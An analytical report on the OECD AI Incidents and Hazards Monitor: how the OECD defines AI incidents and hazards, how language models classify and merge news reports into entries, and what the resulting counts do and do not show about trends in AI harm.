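# The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and its counts

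## What the monitor is and how the OECD defines incidents and hazards

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public website that lists events in which artificial intelligence has caused harm, or plausibly could, and shows how their number changes over time. Software that uses language models sorts press reports from around the world, and each event that qualifies becomes one entry. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes the increase as exponential. Harm from AI may not have risen at the same rate, and judging whether it has depends first on how the OECD defines an incident or a hazard.

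The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 member countries, most of them rich. It works mainly through statistics, shared definitions and non-binding standards, including a set of AI principles it adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024.

### From expert group to monitor

OECD experts began work on AI risk and incidents in 2020. The subject had become pressing by late 2022 because several governments were proposing rules for reporting AI failures but had no common definition of a reportable failure. In *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) argued that shared terms would let a regulator in one country learn from harm in another, and that the terms should be aligned before the reporting schemes start.

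In January 2023 the OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Incidents, with co-chairs from the European Commission, two US government bodies and the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre. The group ran two projects in parallel. One was to produce definitions and a reporting format, and the other was the monitor, which has the support of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity. When the OECD announced a beta version in 2023, under the name AI Incidents Monitor, it said the tool was meant to give AI policymakers real-time evidence and to help in designing the reporting format. The experts also wanted a "reality check" on whether their definitions worked for actual cases.

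The projects ran in parallel, so the monitor was online months before the OECD finalized its definitions in May 2024. The reporting format followed in February 2025.

The OECD's launch announcement for the monitor called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg", and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still describes the entries as probably a subset of what happens. In the 2023 stocktaking paper, Perset and colleagues wrote that more AI in use means more AI systems causing harm, and that an increase in incidents was "inevitable". By that reasoning, the count should rise even if each use of AI becomes no more dangerous than before.

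### The five definitions

The stocktaking covered more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. Nearly all were based on harm, but they defined "incident" differently. In aviation rules, an incident is an event, short of an accident, that affects or could affect safety. The international scale for nuclear events has seven levels and uses "accident" only for level four and above. In technical standards generally, an incident may or may not cause damage.

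The OECD uses "incident" for events in which harm has occurred and "hazard" for those that fall short of harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out five grades of incident and hazard.

An **AI incident** is an event, circumstance or series of events in which AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm in any of four groups. The cause may lie in a system's development, in its use or in a malfunction, and several systems may share in it. A **serious AI incident** has the same structure with a higher bar in each group:

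| Harm group | Enough for an AI incident | Needed for a serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or other harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights and legal obligations | A human rights violation, or a breach of law protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | A serious violation or a serious breach |
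| Property, communities or the environment | Harm | Serious harm |

An **AI disaster** is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Perset and Aranda took this wording from the UN's disaster risk office and the Red Cross.

An **AI hazard** is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. Its definition is otherwise the same as that of an incident. A **serious AI hazard** could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, so its list of harms includes a fifth item, the disruption of a community or society.

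Every disaster is also a serious incident, every serious incident is also an incident, and every serious hazard is also a hazard. A minor breach of copyright, a death and a disaster therefore each add one to the number of incidents, despite differing in severity.

The definition also leaves open what counts as one incident. Under the phrase "event, circumstance or series of events", a single incident can be one car crash or five years of biased decisions by a hiring program. Perset and Aranda chose the phrase partly so that many small incidents could add up to a serious one. That makes sense for a regulator deciding whether to step in, but it doesn't settle whether a thousand rejected applicants are one incident or a thousand.

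A working version of the definition from the stocktaking period described an incident as an event in which an AI system "[allegedly]" caused harm, with the brackets marking an open question. The 2024 definition omits that word, so taken literally it requires that the harm really happened. That can't be established from news reports alone, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify the third-party information on the site. An entry is therefore evidence that a news outlet reported harm, and such reports are usually but not always accurate.

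### What the clarifications let in

Perset and Aranda attached a list of clarifications to the definitions, and almost all of them widen the count.

The OECD's definitions cover misuse, whether intentional or not, and use outside a system's intended purpose. Someone who commits fraud with a voice-cloning tool causes an AI incident even if the tool works perfectly. Harm can also occur before anyone uses the system. For example, training a model on proprietary material could infringe copyright, which would be enough for an incident.

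The harm categories cover more than their names suggest. Health includes mental health. Reputational harm to a person falls under rights, along with hate speech and disinformation, while reputational harm to a company counts as harm to property, as does any financial loss. Damage to an election may fall under critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and under harm to communities elsewhere. Two countries could therefore agree on what happened and still classify it differently, which matters when comparing types of harm across countries.

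The phrase "directly or indirectly" may widen the count most, and Perset and Aranda give no test for how long the causal chain can be. Participants in the OECD's 2022 workshops had already warned that such chains are hard to prove. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) offers one possible test for the same phrase in the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk. Under that test, the incident is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have occurred, in the form it took, without the incident. A human decision in between does not break the chain. If an AI system misreads a scan and the physician then chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the harm.

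Near misses count as hazards, as are "AI-related risks" to the extent that they could lead to incidents. The experts first planned a separate category for near misses, between hazard and incident. According to the stocktaking paper by Perset and colleagues, they dropped it because nobody could say objectively when a hazard had come close enough to harm to count as a near miss.

### Three invented cases

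Suppose a pharmacy chain uses AI to read handwritten prescriptions.

In one branch, the software reads 5 milligrams as 50. The pharmacist dispenses the larger dose, and the patient spends two weeks in hospital. This is an AI incident because the error harmed the patient's health. It still counts even though the pharmacist dispensed the drug, because the definition includes harm that an AI system leads to "indirectly". It also looks like a serious incident, though Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define "serious".

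In another branch the software makes the same mistake, but the pharmacist notices before handing over the pills. Nobody is harmed, so this is a near miss and therefore a hazard. Under the 2023 working terms it might not have counted as a near miss, because the harm had to be avoided by circumstance and not by safety measures, and a pharmacist's check is a safety measure. The 2024 paper drops this condition and defines a near miss as any event that could have led to an incident.

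Suppose instead that nothing has gone wrong anywhere, but a patients' group tells a newspaper that software of this kind will sooner or later poison someone. The warning is not itself the use or malfunction of an AI system, but the chain's use of the software is a "circumstance", and the group has described a plausible route from it to harm. The clarification about AI-related risks doesn't settle whether this counts as a hazard, since calling something a risk already implies that it could lead to an incident. A careful reader of the definitions could defend either answer. If it does count, the software was already a hazard on the day the chain installed it, but it could be counted only once the newspaper reported the warning.

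The last case complicates the count because hazard entries can increase when people issue more warnings, even if AI systems behave no differently.

### Comparison with the EU's "serious incident"

Perset and Aranda based their definition of a serious incident on the AI Act while the law was still in draft, and they reprinted the version that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024. The final text of Article 3(49) has the same four parts. Its wording on health and infrastructure is nearly the same as the OECD's, but the rest is mostly narrower.

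The EU's list of what can suffer serious harm omits communities. Its rights clause covers only obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, and does not name labour or intellectual property rights. That clause also lacks the word "serious", so as written it sets a lower threshold for rights violations than the OECD's definition. The European Commission's draft guidance would raise that threshold by requiring reports only for infringements that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The draft also limits causation to cases where people use a system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, whereas the OECD includes all misuse.

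The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* begins with a case that shows how much these differences can matter. A woman gave 830,000 euros to fraudsters after deepfake videos convinced her that she was in contact with Brad Pitt. This is plainly an AI incident under the 2024 definitions, which cover both misuse and financial loss. It would probably never lead to a report under Article 73 of the AI Act, because that article places the reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, and an ordinary video generator is not normally a high-risk system.

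The largest difference is that the EU has no counterpart to the OECD's hazard, because the final Article 3(49) does not cover harm that has not happened. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did, since it included any incident that "might have led or might lead" to the listed harms. The Act also does not define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one.

The Act's first major revision, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the definition in Article 3(49). It postponed the core rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for those listed by area of use and to August 2028 for those in regulated products. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad complaints from industry that even this narrower definition contains many vague or undefined terms.

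### The case for breadth, and the trouble with "plausibly"

The OECD had a good reason to define its terms broadly. Its members have different laws, and Perset and Aranda wanted definitions that all of them could use while each chose which incidents and hazards to deal with. A country that cares only about deaths and failed power grids can use the serious incidents and ignore the rest. The OECD can also narrow the definitions later, but if it had started with narrow ones, it couldn't go back and recover the near misses they left out.

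This argument works well for a reporting scheme, in which each authority applies its own filter, but less well for a published total. Anyone who quotes the monitor's overall figure is using the widest scope available, probably without meaning to.

A more serious objection is that "plausibly" sets no minimum probability and no time limit. It does not distinguish a car that has just run a red light from one that might run one next year. Nearly any AI system in use could plausibly infringe someone's rights or cost someone money. The stocktaking paper gives low-quality training data and a system's ability to draw inferences without human review as potential hazards. On that reading, a large share of the world's software would count as a hazard. In the same paper, Perset and colleagues suggested reserving the term "serious hazard" for cases with a high probability of leading to a serious incident,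 but the 2024 definition of a serious hazard uses "could plausibly" instead.

One goal of the stocktaking paper was a definition with clear criteria, so that similar events would end up in the same category. The 2024 text comes reasonably close to that for incidents, but not for hazards. The lack of a numerical threshold for hazards can be defended, because any number would be arbitrary and nobody could estimate the probabilities from a press report. The stocktaking paper makes a similar point about severity, noting that words without numbers are subjective and that a limit in dollars would mean different things in different countries. Merging near misses into hazards didn't make the criteria clear. The experts no longer have to say how close to harm is close enough, but hazards still have to be separated from ordinary use of AI, and the monitor uses a language model to do that.

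Other researchers define these terms differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition counts any event that caused harm or could have, so the prescription that the pharmacist caught is an incident under their definition and a hazard under the OECD's. They also distinguish near misses, which are events, from hazards, which are conditions of a system that exist before anything happens. The OECD's "hazard" covers both. Because definitions differ, two databases could record the same events and publish quite different numbers of incidents.

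The upper grades are not settled either. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that there are still no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for international coordination.

### The reporting framework of 2025

The expert group also produced a standard form for reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, the monitor itself, and the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose human editors review each case. The framework keeps the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and adds 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

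Seven of these are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Severity follows the five grades of 2024. The monitor's own severity labels, as Perset and colleagues described them in the same paper, were cruder. They ran from hazard to injury to death and related mostly to physical harm, which made it hard to grade fraud or discrimination.

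The optional criteria matter more than the required ones for studying trends. They include the date of the incident, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it. Keeping the list of required answers short makes reporting easier, but it also means a valid report can omit when and where the harm took place. A question about breadth of deployment is also optional, with answers ranging from a pilot project to use across many sectors and countries. This is the closest the form comes to recording exposure, meaning how much AI is in use in ways that could cause the harm in question. Calculating a rate from the number of incidents requires some measure of exposure.

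The framework is meant to complement national reporting rules, and the OECD encourages authorities to try it. As early as 2023, the OECD also planned to let people submit reports directly to the monitor and to add court judgments and the decisions of supervisory authorities. It describes the submission process as still in development and the court and regulatory material as a next step, so news articles remain the monitor's source.

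## How the monitor turns news articles into a count

Every entry begins in Event Registry, a news platform that collects articles from around the world and groups those about the same occurrence into one event. A train crash covered by forty newspapers becomes one event with forty articles. Event Registry tags each event with the concepts it involves, and the monitor takes only those with an AI-related tag, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car or facial recognition. The OECD estimates that about 1,000 events a day have such a tag.

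The tags filter events before any language model processes them. For example, if a scoring program wrongly cuts off a family's housing benefit and the local paper blames "a computer error", Event Registry may not tag the event as AI, and no later step can recover it.

It is unclear how much news Event Registry processes for the monitor. The OECD's method page gives a figure of more than 150,000 articles a day. The OECD's launch announcement gave 150,000 news *sources* and over a million stories a day, and its description of the monitor's older method gives 150,000 articles a day, all in English. Each figure may have been right for some part of the service at some time. This matters because adding sources or languages would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

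### Two classifiers and a vote

In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine-learning system with one built on large language models. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o then reads the remaining summaries and labels each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Because GPT-4o reads only those summaries, it cannot restore an event that the small model discarded by mistake.

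The models then classify each of the event's articles, this time from its text, and the event takes the most common label. In the OECD's example, an event starts out as an incident and has three articles. The models label two of them hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. The monitor's headline total includes both incidents and hazards, so this step doesn't change it.

The vote can also misclassify an event. If a hospital's AI triage tool sent home a patient who was having a heart attack, one local paper might report what happened, and two national papers might then run articles about whether such tools are safe, without saying that anyone was hurt. The event would be classified as a hazard by two to one, even though a patient was harmed.

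The OECD does not explain how it breaks ties, or how it counts articles that the models label unrelated. It says that an event becomes "unrelated" if none of its articles is about an incident or hazard. Read literally, that means one article in ten is enough to keep an event, even though the majority label would be "unrelated". Heavy coverage would then make false entries more likely. If the models independently mislabel 5% of articles about harmless events, a harmless event with one article would be kept 5% of the time, and one with ten articles about 40% of the time. Newspapers often reprint the same agency text, so the errors wouldn't be independent and the gap would be smaller.

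### Titles, summaries and labels

Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the entry's title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. The OECD aims to balance popularity with fair geographical coverage.

The model does this once, when the entry goes online, so someone listed as injured who dies two weeks later may stay listed as injured. The summary and the incident-or-hazard label also come from separate steps, so they can contradict each other, as they do in a November 2026 entry on cybercrime in Hyderabad.

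The OECD named the same three models in December 2026 as in September 2025. OpenAI didn't release o3-mini until January 2025, so the OECD must have changed part of the process after the official start date of November 2024. All three models are now old, and some of the monitor's recent entries are about GPT-6.

The list of models may be out of date, because the classification has changed without any update to the method page. The page still describes three classes, but each entry on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a short AI-written rationale for its label, and by 30 June 2026 these rationales also included the term "Complementary Information", meaning updates on past incidents or responses to them. By 1 October they also included "Beneficial Use", for AI used to prevent harm from another source. Both terms still appeared in November. Events in either class should stay out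 of the count.

The second addition should exclude cases like one from June, when the monitor listed a student app for predicting forest fires as a hazard on the grounds that it could plausibly lead to *preventing* harm. Hazard counts from before and after the summer of 2026 therefore follow somewhat different rules, and the OECD's method page gives no date for the change.

### One accident, one to three entries

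The pipeline runs daily and handles events from one to four days old. This gives newspapers time to cover a story and Event Registry time to group the articles. For four days after an event, new articles about it go into the existing entry. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be "misclassified as a separate event".

Suppose a driverless shuttle hits a cyclist on a Monday and breaks her leg. Event Registry groups the first reports, the classifiers label the event an incident, and the monitor adds one entry. Articles published through Friday go into the same entry.

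In June the cyclist sues the operator, and newspapers cover the suit. These articles fall far outside the window, so the classifiers process the lawsuit as a new event. They may label it Complementary Information, in which case the count stays at one. But the articles also describe a broken leg caused by an AI system, which is enough for the lawsuit to qualify as an incident. Real lawsuits do get their own entries, such as one dated 29 September 2026 for a suit against OpenAI over an attack that its models carried out in July.

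If the lawsuit does get a label, the merging step can still combine it with the accident. Software turns each entry's summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software then finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them belongs with it. If one does, the software merges the two entries.

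The monitor will probably merge the shuttle lawsuit with the original accident if the lawsuit's summary names the town, the operator and the collision. It may not merge them if there have been a dozen similar crashes since March, because the accident could then rank eleventh and o3-mini would never compare the two. The merge could also fail if the summary is mostly about product liability and hardly mentions the crash.

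News articles about a verdict the following year go through the same steps. The monitor might add them to the accident's entry, add them to the lawsuit's entry if it has one, or create a new entry. One broken leg can therefore add one, two or three entries to the total, and any later entries would fall in months when the shuttle hurt nobody.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, expect the window to have "a real impact" on the monitor's counts, because articles about an incident often appear months or even years later. They also found that the filters let through composite reports, which are articles about a pattern or a statistic, such as a rise in deepfake scams. These reports are hard to merge because they don't describe a single event that could match another entry.

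The monitor can also wrongly merge separate events. One December 2026 entry combines a simulated attack in the UK with a real one in Canada, and the Canadian attack also has its own entry.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents drawn from news, uses a similar process but searches for possible matches in two ways. One search compares the full text of reports, and the other compares structured descriptions that list the actors, the AI systems, the cause and the result. A model then checks the candidates from both searches pair by pair. The second search should help with a case like the shuttle lawsuit, where later coverage uses legal language but involves the same people and vehicle.

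*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) measured how well a method could match new reports to known incidents, using 3,805 reports about 815 incidents in the AIID. Human editors had already grouped those reports, so the correct matches were known. The OECD's method page gives no results from such a test.

### Why rare targets are hard

The OECD gives two figures for how many entries the process produces. Its summary table lists about 1,000 AI events a day "resulting in around 10" incidents or hazards, and a note below the table gives an average of 30. Both figures were already there in September 2025. One may be older than the other.

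The site's running total offers a rough check. It rose from about 16,133 on 30 June 2026 to 17,991 on 1 October, or 20 a day, and from 18,935 on 12 November to 19,533 on 2 December, or 30 a day. The higher figure was therefore the better one by late 2026, though changes to older entries can also affect the total.

Only 1% to 3% of AI events end up in the monitor, which makes accuracy hard to achieve. Two measures of accuracy are precision, the share of entries that qualify, and recall, the share of qualifying events that the monitor finds.

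The error rates in this example are invented. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 events qualify, and the models find all 10 but also wrongly pass 1% of the other 990. That adds about 10 false entries, so precision is about 50% even though the models classified 99% of the events correctly. If 30 events qualify and the error rates stay the same, the models still add about 10 false entries, but precision is about 75%.

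False entries also affect the trend. Suppose AI news doubles to 2,000 events a day but still only 10 qualify. The same 1% error rate now produces about 20 false entries, so the daily count rises 50%, from 20 to 30, with no additional harm.

Using two models in sequence should reduce this problem. If each passed 10% of unrelated events, and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. But the two models come from the same company and read the same summary, so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

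The error rates are unknown because the OECD's method page gives neither precision nor recall for the current process. The OECD says there that it aims for reliability "to the best extent possible", cannot guarantee that the information is accurate or complete, and does not endorse any article or incident by including it. It adds on the front page that nobody should report the information as the official view of the OECD or its members. Between June and October 2026, the OECD changed the site's subtitle from a monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources" to a "media discourse monitor", which better describes a tool that counts news.

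A proper test would be feasible. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes one for a project that uses a language model to label incidents by type and severity. Human reviewers first labelled incidents independently and then resolved their disagreements. The team tested its existing model and seven others against the agreed labels. Where a model agreed with the reviewers much less often than the reviewers had agreed with each other, the team rewrote the instructions.

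The OECD could estimate precision in much the same way, by having people check a random sample of entries. Estimating recall would take more work, since reviewers would also need a sample of the 970 or more events that the process rejects each day. Outsiders can't estimate recall from the website, because it lists only the events that passed. Even checking those is slow, since the site allows downloads of at most 100 results at a time, as Mengesha and colleagues found.

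### The older method and the re-annotation

The OECD published accuracy figures for the method it used before November 2024. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a classifier that was built on RoBERTa, an earlier and much smaller language model, and processed one sentence at a time. Software first picked out the people, companies and products named in a sentence, such as Tesla, Autopilot and a woman killed in a crash. For each pair of names, the classifier estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both.

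Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, who helped to build the monitor, describe it in a 2024 paper in Slovenian, *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*. The system worked from the titles, summaries and first paragraphs of articles, and was fully automatic. The researchers mention manual checking only as a possible later addition.

The classifier's published precision of 89% and recall of 90% sound better than they are. The test set had 245 incidents and 94 other examples, so a program that answered "incident" every time would have scored 72% for precision and 100% for recall. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94 negative examples, or more than a quarter. The developers deliberately picked negatives that resembled incidents, so the error rate on ordinary news was probably far lower, but it can't be calculated from this test.

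The details attached to each entry were less reliable. A second model identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 76% for severity. The monitor could also link an entry to the wrong country. When Grobelnik and colleagues searched it for Slovenia, one of the two results was about Microsoft's carbon emissions, because an article had compared the company's electricity use with Slovenia's.

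The older system also used a different definition of an incident or hazard, which covered "deviations from expected performance" that might compromise safety or fairness. It treated even a simple statistical credit score as AI. The switch in November 2024 therefore changed what the monitor was meant to count as well as its method of counting.

To make the series consistent, the OECD is reclassifying its older entries with the current method. It said in September 2025 that this work was under way and repeated the same wording in December 2026. Until the work is finished, the series mixes two methods, and the totals for past years can still change.

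Re-annotation may also remove false entries from the years before November 2024 without restoring real incidents that the old classifier missed. The OECD says it is applying the new method to "historical incidents and hazards", which suggests that it is rechecking events already in the monitor rather than searching the old news again. If the old classifier missed many incidents, the counts for those years would be too low, and the growth since then would look steeper than it was.

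## What the published counts show over time and by theme, sector, harm and country

The OECD's main measure of growth comes from this partly reclassified series. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) gives an average monthly count of 92 for 2022 and 324 for 2025. That is a 3.5-fold rise in three years, or about 52% a year.

Two averages can't confirm the OECD's description of the increase as exponential, because they fit a straight line just as well. Growth of 52% a year would bring the 2026 average to about 490 a month, while adding 77 to the monthly average each year would bring it to about 400. Checking 2026 against either figure requires knowing whether the averages include hazards, which is hard to determine.

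### Do the averages include hazards?

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI data from Stanford University's HAI institute, charts the monitor's monthly figures. They peak at 435 in January 2026, and the average for the six months ending then is 326. January was therefore more than 40% above the average for the previous five months, which was about 304. The link under the chart leads to a search restricted to incidents, so these figures exclude hazards.

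Figures near 500 for the same month also circulate, and the omission of hazards probably explains part of the gap. In spring 2026 the monitor had 14,530 entries, which Mengesha and colleagues divide into 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. At that ratio, 435 incidents would come with about 250 hazards, for a total near 690, which is well above 500. The count also depends on the date of the search, because Stanford HAI's search ended on 2 February, when the monitor was still processing the last days of January, and the OECD can reclassify or merge entries at any time.

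The OECD's figure of 324 for 2025 may count incidents alone, since it is close to Stanford HAI's 326. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar figure of about 330 "AI incident reports" a month for 2025, but people often use that phrase for hazards too.

The totals suggest that the figure of 324 does not cover only incidents. If it did, 2025 would account for about 3,900 of the 9,218 incidents and 2022 for about 1,100, and the first four months of 2026 would add roughly 1,300 at Stanford HAI's six-month average. That would leave about 2,900 for 2023, 2024 and every year before 2022. Even if the monitor had no incidents from before 2022, the average for 2023 and 2024 would be at most about 120 a month, and nearly all the growth since 2022 would have to fall in 2025.

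If 324 is the 2025 average for incidents and hazards combined, that problem disappears. But the counts in the early months must then have been far lower, because incidents alone nearly reached 324 from August to December. The combined reading seems somewhat more likely, but neither fits well.

### The running total

The site also shows a combined total for incidents and hazards across the whole monitor. The 2026 figures in this table all come from the OECD's website except the spring total, which comes from Mengesha and colleagues.

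| Date | Entries in the monitor | Average change per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 12,883 | Older method |
| Spring 2026 | 14,530 | Not comparable |
| 3 May 2026 | 14,652 | Exact spring date not given |
| 30 June 2026 | 16,133 | 26 |
| 15 September 2026 | 17,629 | 19 |
| 12 November 2026 | 18,935 | 23 |
| 28 November 2026 | 19,438 | 31 |
| 6 December 2026 | 19,660 | 28 |

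From 3 May to 12 November the total grew by 4,283, or about 22 a day (roughly 675 a month). Since then it has grown by about 30 a day (roughly 920 a month).

The size of this increase, and whether growth sped up or slowed down, depends on the unresolved question about hazards. If the 2025 average of 324 a month includes them, the monthly rate doubled between 2025 and the middle of 2026, which is faster than 52% annual growth. If 324 covers incidents alone, adding hazards at the spring ratio brings 2025 to about 510 a month, and the increase is only about a third.

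The running total is also an imperfect measure of new events. It rises when the OECD adds an entry for an old event and falls when the OECD removes or merges entries, so some of the 30 a day may be events from earlier years. Changes in classification also affect the total. The slowest stretch in the table, from July to mid-September, roughly coincides with the introduction of the "Beneficial Use" class, though a quiet summer for news could also explain the slowdown.

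### The entries that disappeared

Between August 2024 and spring 2026 the total rose by only 1,647, even though the monitor was adding hundreds of entries a month. Re-annotation must therefore have removed thousands of older ones. A rough minimum is easy to work out:

- The spring 2026 total was 14,530.
- Twelve months at 324 gives about 3,890 entries for 2025.
- Four months at 326 gives about 1,300 for early 2026.
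- Subtracting both leaves about 9,340 entries for all the years before 2025.

The monitor had 12,883 entries in August 2024, so at least 3,500 of them, more than a quarter, are gone. The real number is probably higher, because the 9,340 includes any entries from the last four months of 2024, which the August total could not have included. The figure for early 2026 also leaves out hazards, and the 2025 figure may too. Correcting any of these would reduce the number of old entries remaining and increase the number lost.

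Most of the missing entries must come from 2023 and 2024. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reproduces an early OECD chart in which the count stays below 100 for just over seven years, then climbs steeply from February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, to more than 600. The current average of 92 for 2022 is close to the level in that chart, so there were few entries to remove from the earlier years.

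*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses the old series up to October 2024, combining incidents and hazards. It gives about 20 a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. That peak is more than two and a half times the average the OECD now gives for 2025. In the old data, the count surged within months of ChatGPT's release to a level that the monitor's rate of additions did not pass again until late 2026. The revised data show a slower climb.

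The totals can't show why the entries were removed. Presumably some were false, some were duplicates, and some met the older, looser definition but not the 2024 one. Work based on the old series needs redoing. *Supervision policies*, for example, projected more than 2,500 incidents a month by 2030 in its worst case, starting from a peak that the OECD has since revised down.

Published figures can differ widely, as a third analysis of the old data shows. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), from Fordham University, covers 3,494 records that the researchers extracted from the site in October 2024. It gives an average of 95.9 a month after ChatGPT's release, while other users of the monitor were reporting more than 500. The sample was about 27% of the entries the monitor had listed that August. The paper also describes a rise from 12.0 to 95.9 a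 month as 4.6-fold, but the rise is eightfold.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD says above its list of entries that incidents are getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk the monitor's developers gave at an AI conference in Singapore in January, differs slightly. It reported that the number of incidents was rising while the rate relative to all detected AI events "remains stable".

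The share is the number of entries divided by the number of events that Event Registry tags as being about AI. Claims that the share is falling and that it is stable can both be true for different periods, for instance if it dropped after 2023 and then levelled off.

Both descriptions are harder to reconcile with late 2026. The monitor averaged about 11 entries a day in 2025, or 17 if hazards have to be added, and the recent rate is about 30. If AI news had stayed at the OECD's estimate of 1,000 events a day, the share would have risen from between 1% and 2% to about 3%. For the share to have fallen, AI news must have grown even faster than the entries did, which is possible given how much AI news there was in 2026. But the OECD used the same sentence on 3 May and 6 December, although the monitor gained 5,000 entries between those dates, so the sentence may be out of date.

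One advantage of dividing by AI news is that the share should change much less than the raw count if Event Registry adds newspapers or languages. Such an addition should raise both the number of entries and the number of AI events.

The share still doesn't measure risk, because its denominator is the number of AI events in the news, not the amount of AI use. Suppose 100 hospitals use an AI tool for reading scans, and its errors lead to 10 entries out of 1,000 AI events. The next year 1,000 hospitals use the tool, its errors lead to 30 entries, and a stock market boom doubles AI news to 2,000 events. The share has risen from 1% to 1.5%, while reported errors per hospital have fallen by 70%. With different numbers, the share could fall while the tool became more dangerous.

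The classifiers' false entries could also keep the share stable, because their number rises in proportion to AI news regardless of how much harm occurs.

### Fourteen themes

The OECD's trends paper sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It then classifies each theme as increasing, intermittent or declining, based on its share of the coverage.

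A theme can therefore count as declining while the number of entries in it grows. If self-driving cars made up 30% of entries in 2022 and 12% in 2025, the OECD's averages would put them at 28 entries a month in 2022 and 39 in 2025. The theme would count as declining even though its monthly entries had risen by about 40%.

The Fordham analysis found that, in the older data, the vocabulary of the entries moved away from facial recognition and autonomous vehicles after November 2022 and towards ChatGPT, hallucination and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safety rules. When the OECD launched the monitor, it gave generative AI as an example of a concept whose incidents had grown rapidly since that month. The shift doesn't imply that self-driving cars became safer, because newspapers had a new kind of AI to write about and hundreds of millions of people had begun using it.

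The boundaries between themes are also unclear. When the Fordham researchers sorted the same records with several statistical methods, the results matched 84% to 89% of the time for autonomous vehicles but only 66% to 68% for facial recognition. Small changes in the share of a theme with unclear boundaries are therefore weak evidence of a real change. For example, a hack that exposes personal data could go under cyberattacks or privacy, so a fall in privacy's share might mean only that more privacy stories now involve hacking.

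Elections come and go in the news because they happen on fixed dates. The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much AI-made material circulated, because each entry adds one to the count however much material it covers. One OECD entry from November 2026 covers more than 2,500 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated political content in Brazil's elections, including more than 1,100 deepfakes. Another from the same week covers a single altered video of the Spanish prime minister in a Moroccan football shirt.

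Fraud entries vary just as widely. In December 2026 the monitor listed AI-enabled fraud across Brazil as one incident, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. It also listed an attempted romance scam in Taiwan as one incident. Bank staff and police stopped the target, an 81-year-old man, from losing any money.

### Sectors and types of harm

The OECD's site lets visitors filter the entries by sector, harm type, country and other labels, and it calculates summary statistics for each search. These statistics change as the monitor changes, and the OECD's trends paper is organized by theme, so there is no standard set of totals by sector or harm. In the Fordham paper's partial sample of the old data, 29.1% of incidents concerned system safety, 20.6% concerned physical harm, and 70.3% had private companies as the actors. The monitor's current entries don't include "system safety"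 as a harm type, so these figures can't serve as a baseline for later ones.

An entry can carry several of the current labels, so adding up labels does not give the number of entries. The first 18 entries on the OECD's list on 6 December 2026 had 23 industry labels and 21 harm labels, and two entries had no harm label. The industry label "digital security" appeared on seven entries, which is 39% of the entries but 30% of the industry labels, and a chart could legitimately use either percentage.

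Hazards also have harm labels, for harm that has not happened. Two of those 18 entries were labelled "Physical (death)". One was about an investor's warning that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction, and the other was about Tesla's plan to offer autonomous driving worldwide by 2027. A search for deaths will mix actual and possible deaths unless the user also excludes hazards. The difference was easier to notice in May 2026, when each entry had a severity line giving "AI incident" or "AI hazard". By mid-September the line was gone, and readers of the list had to look for the distinction in the AI-written rationale.

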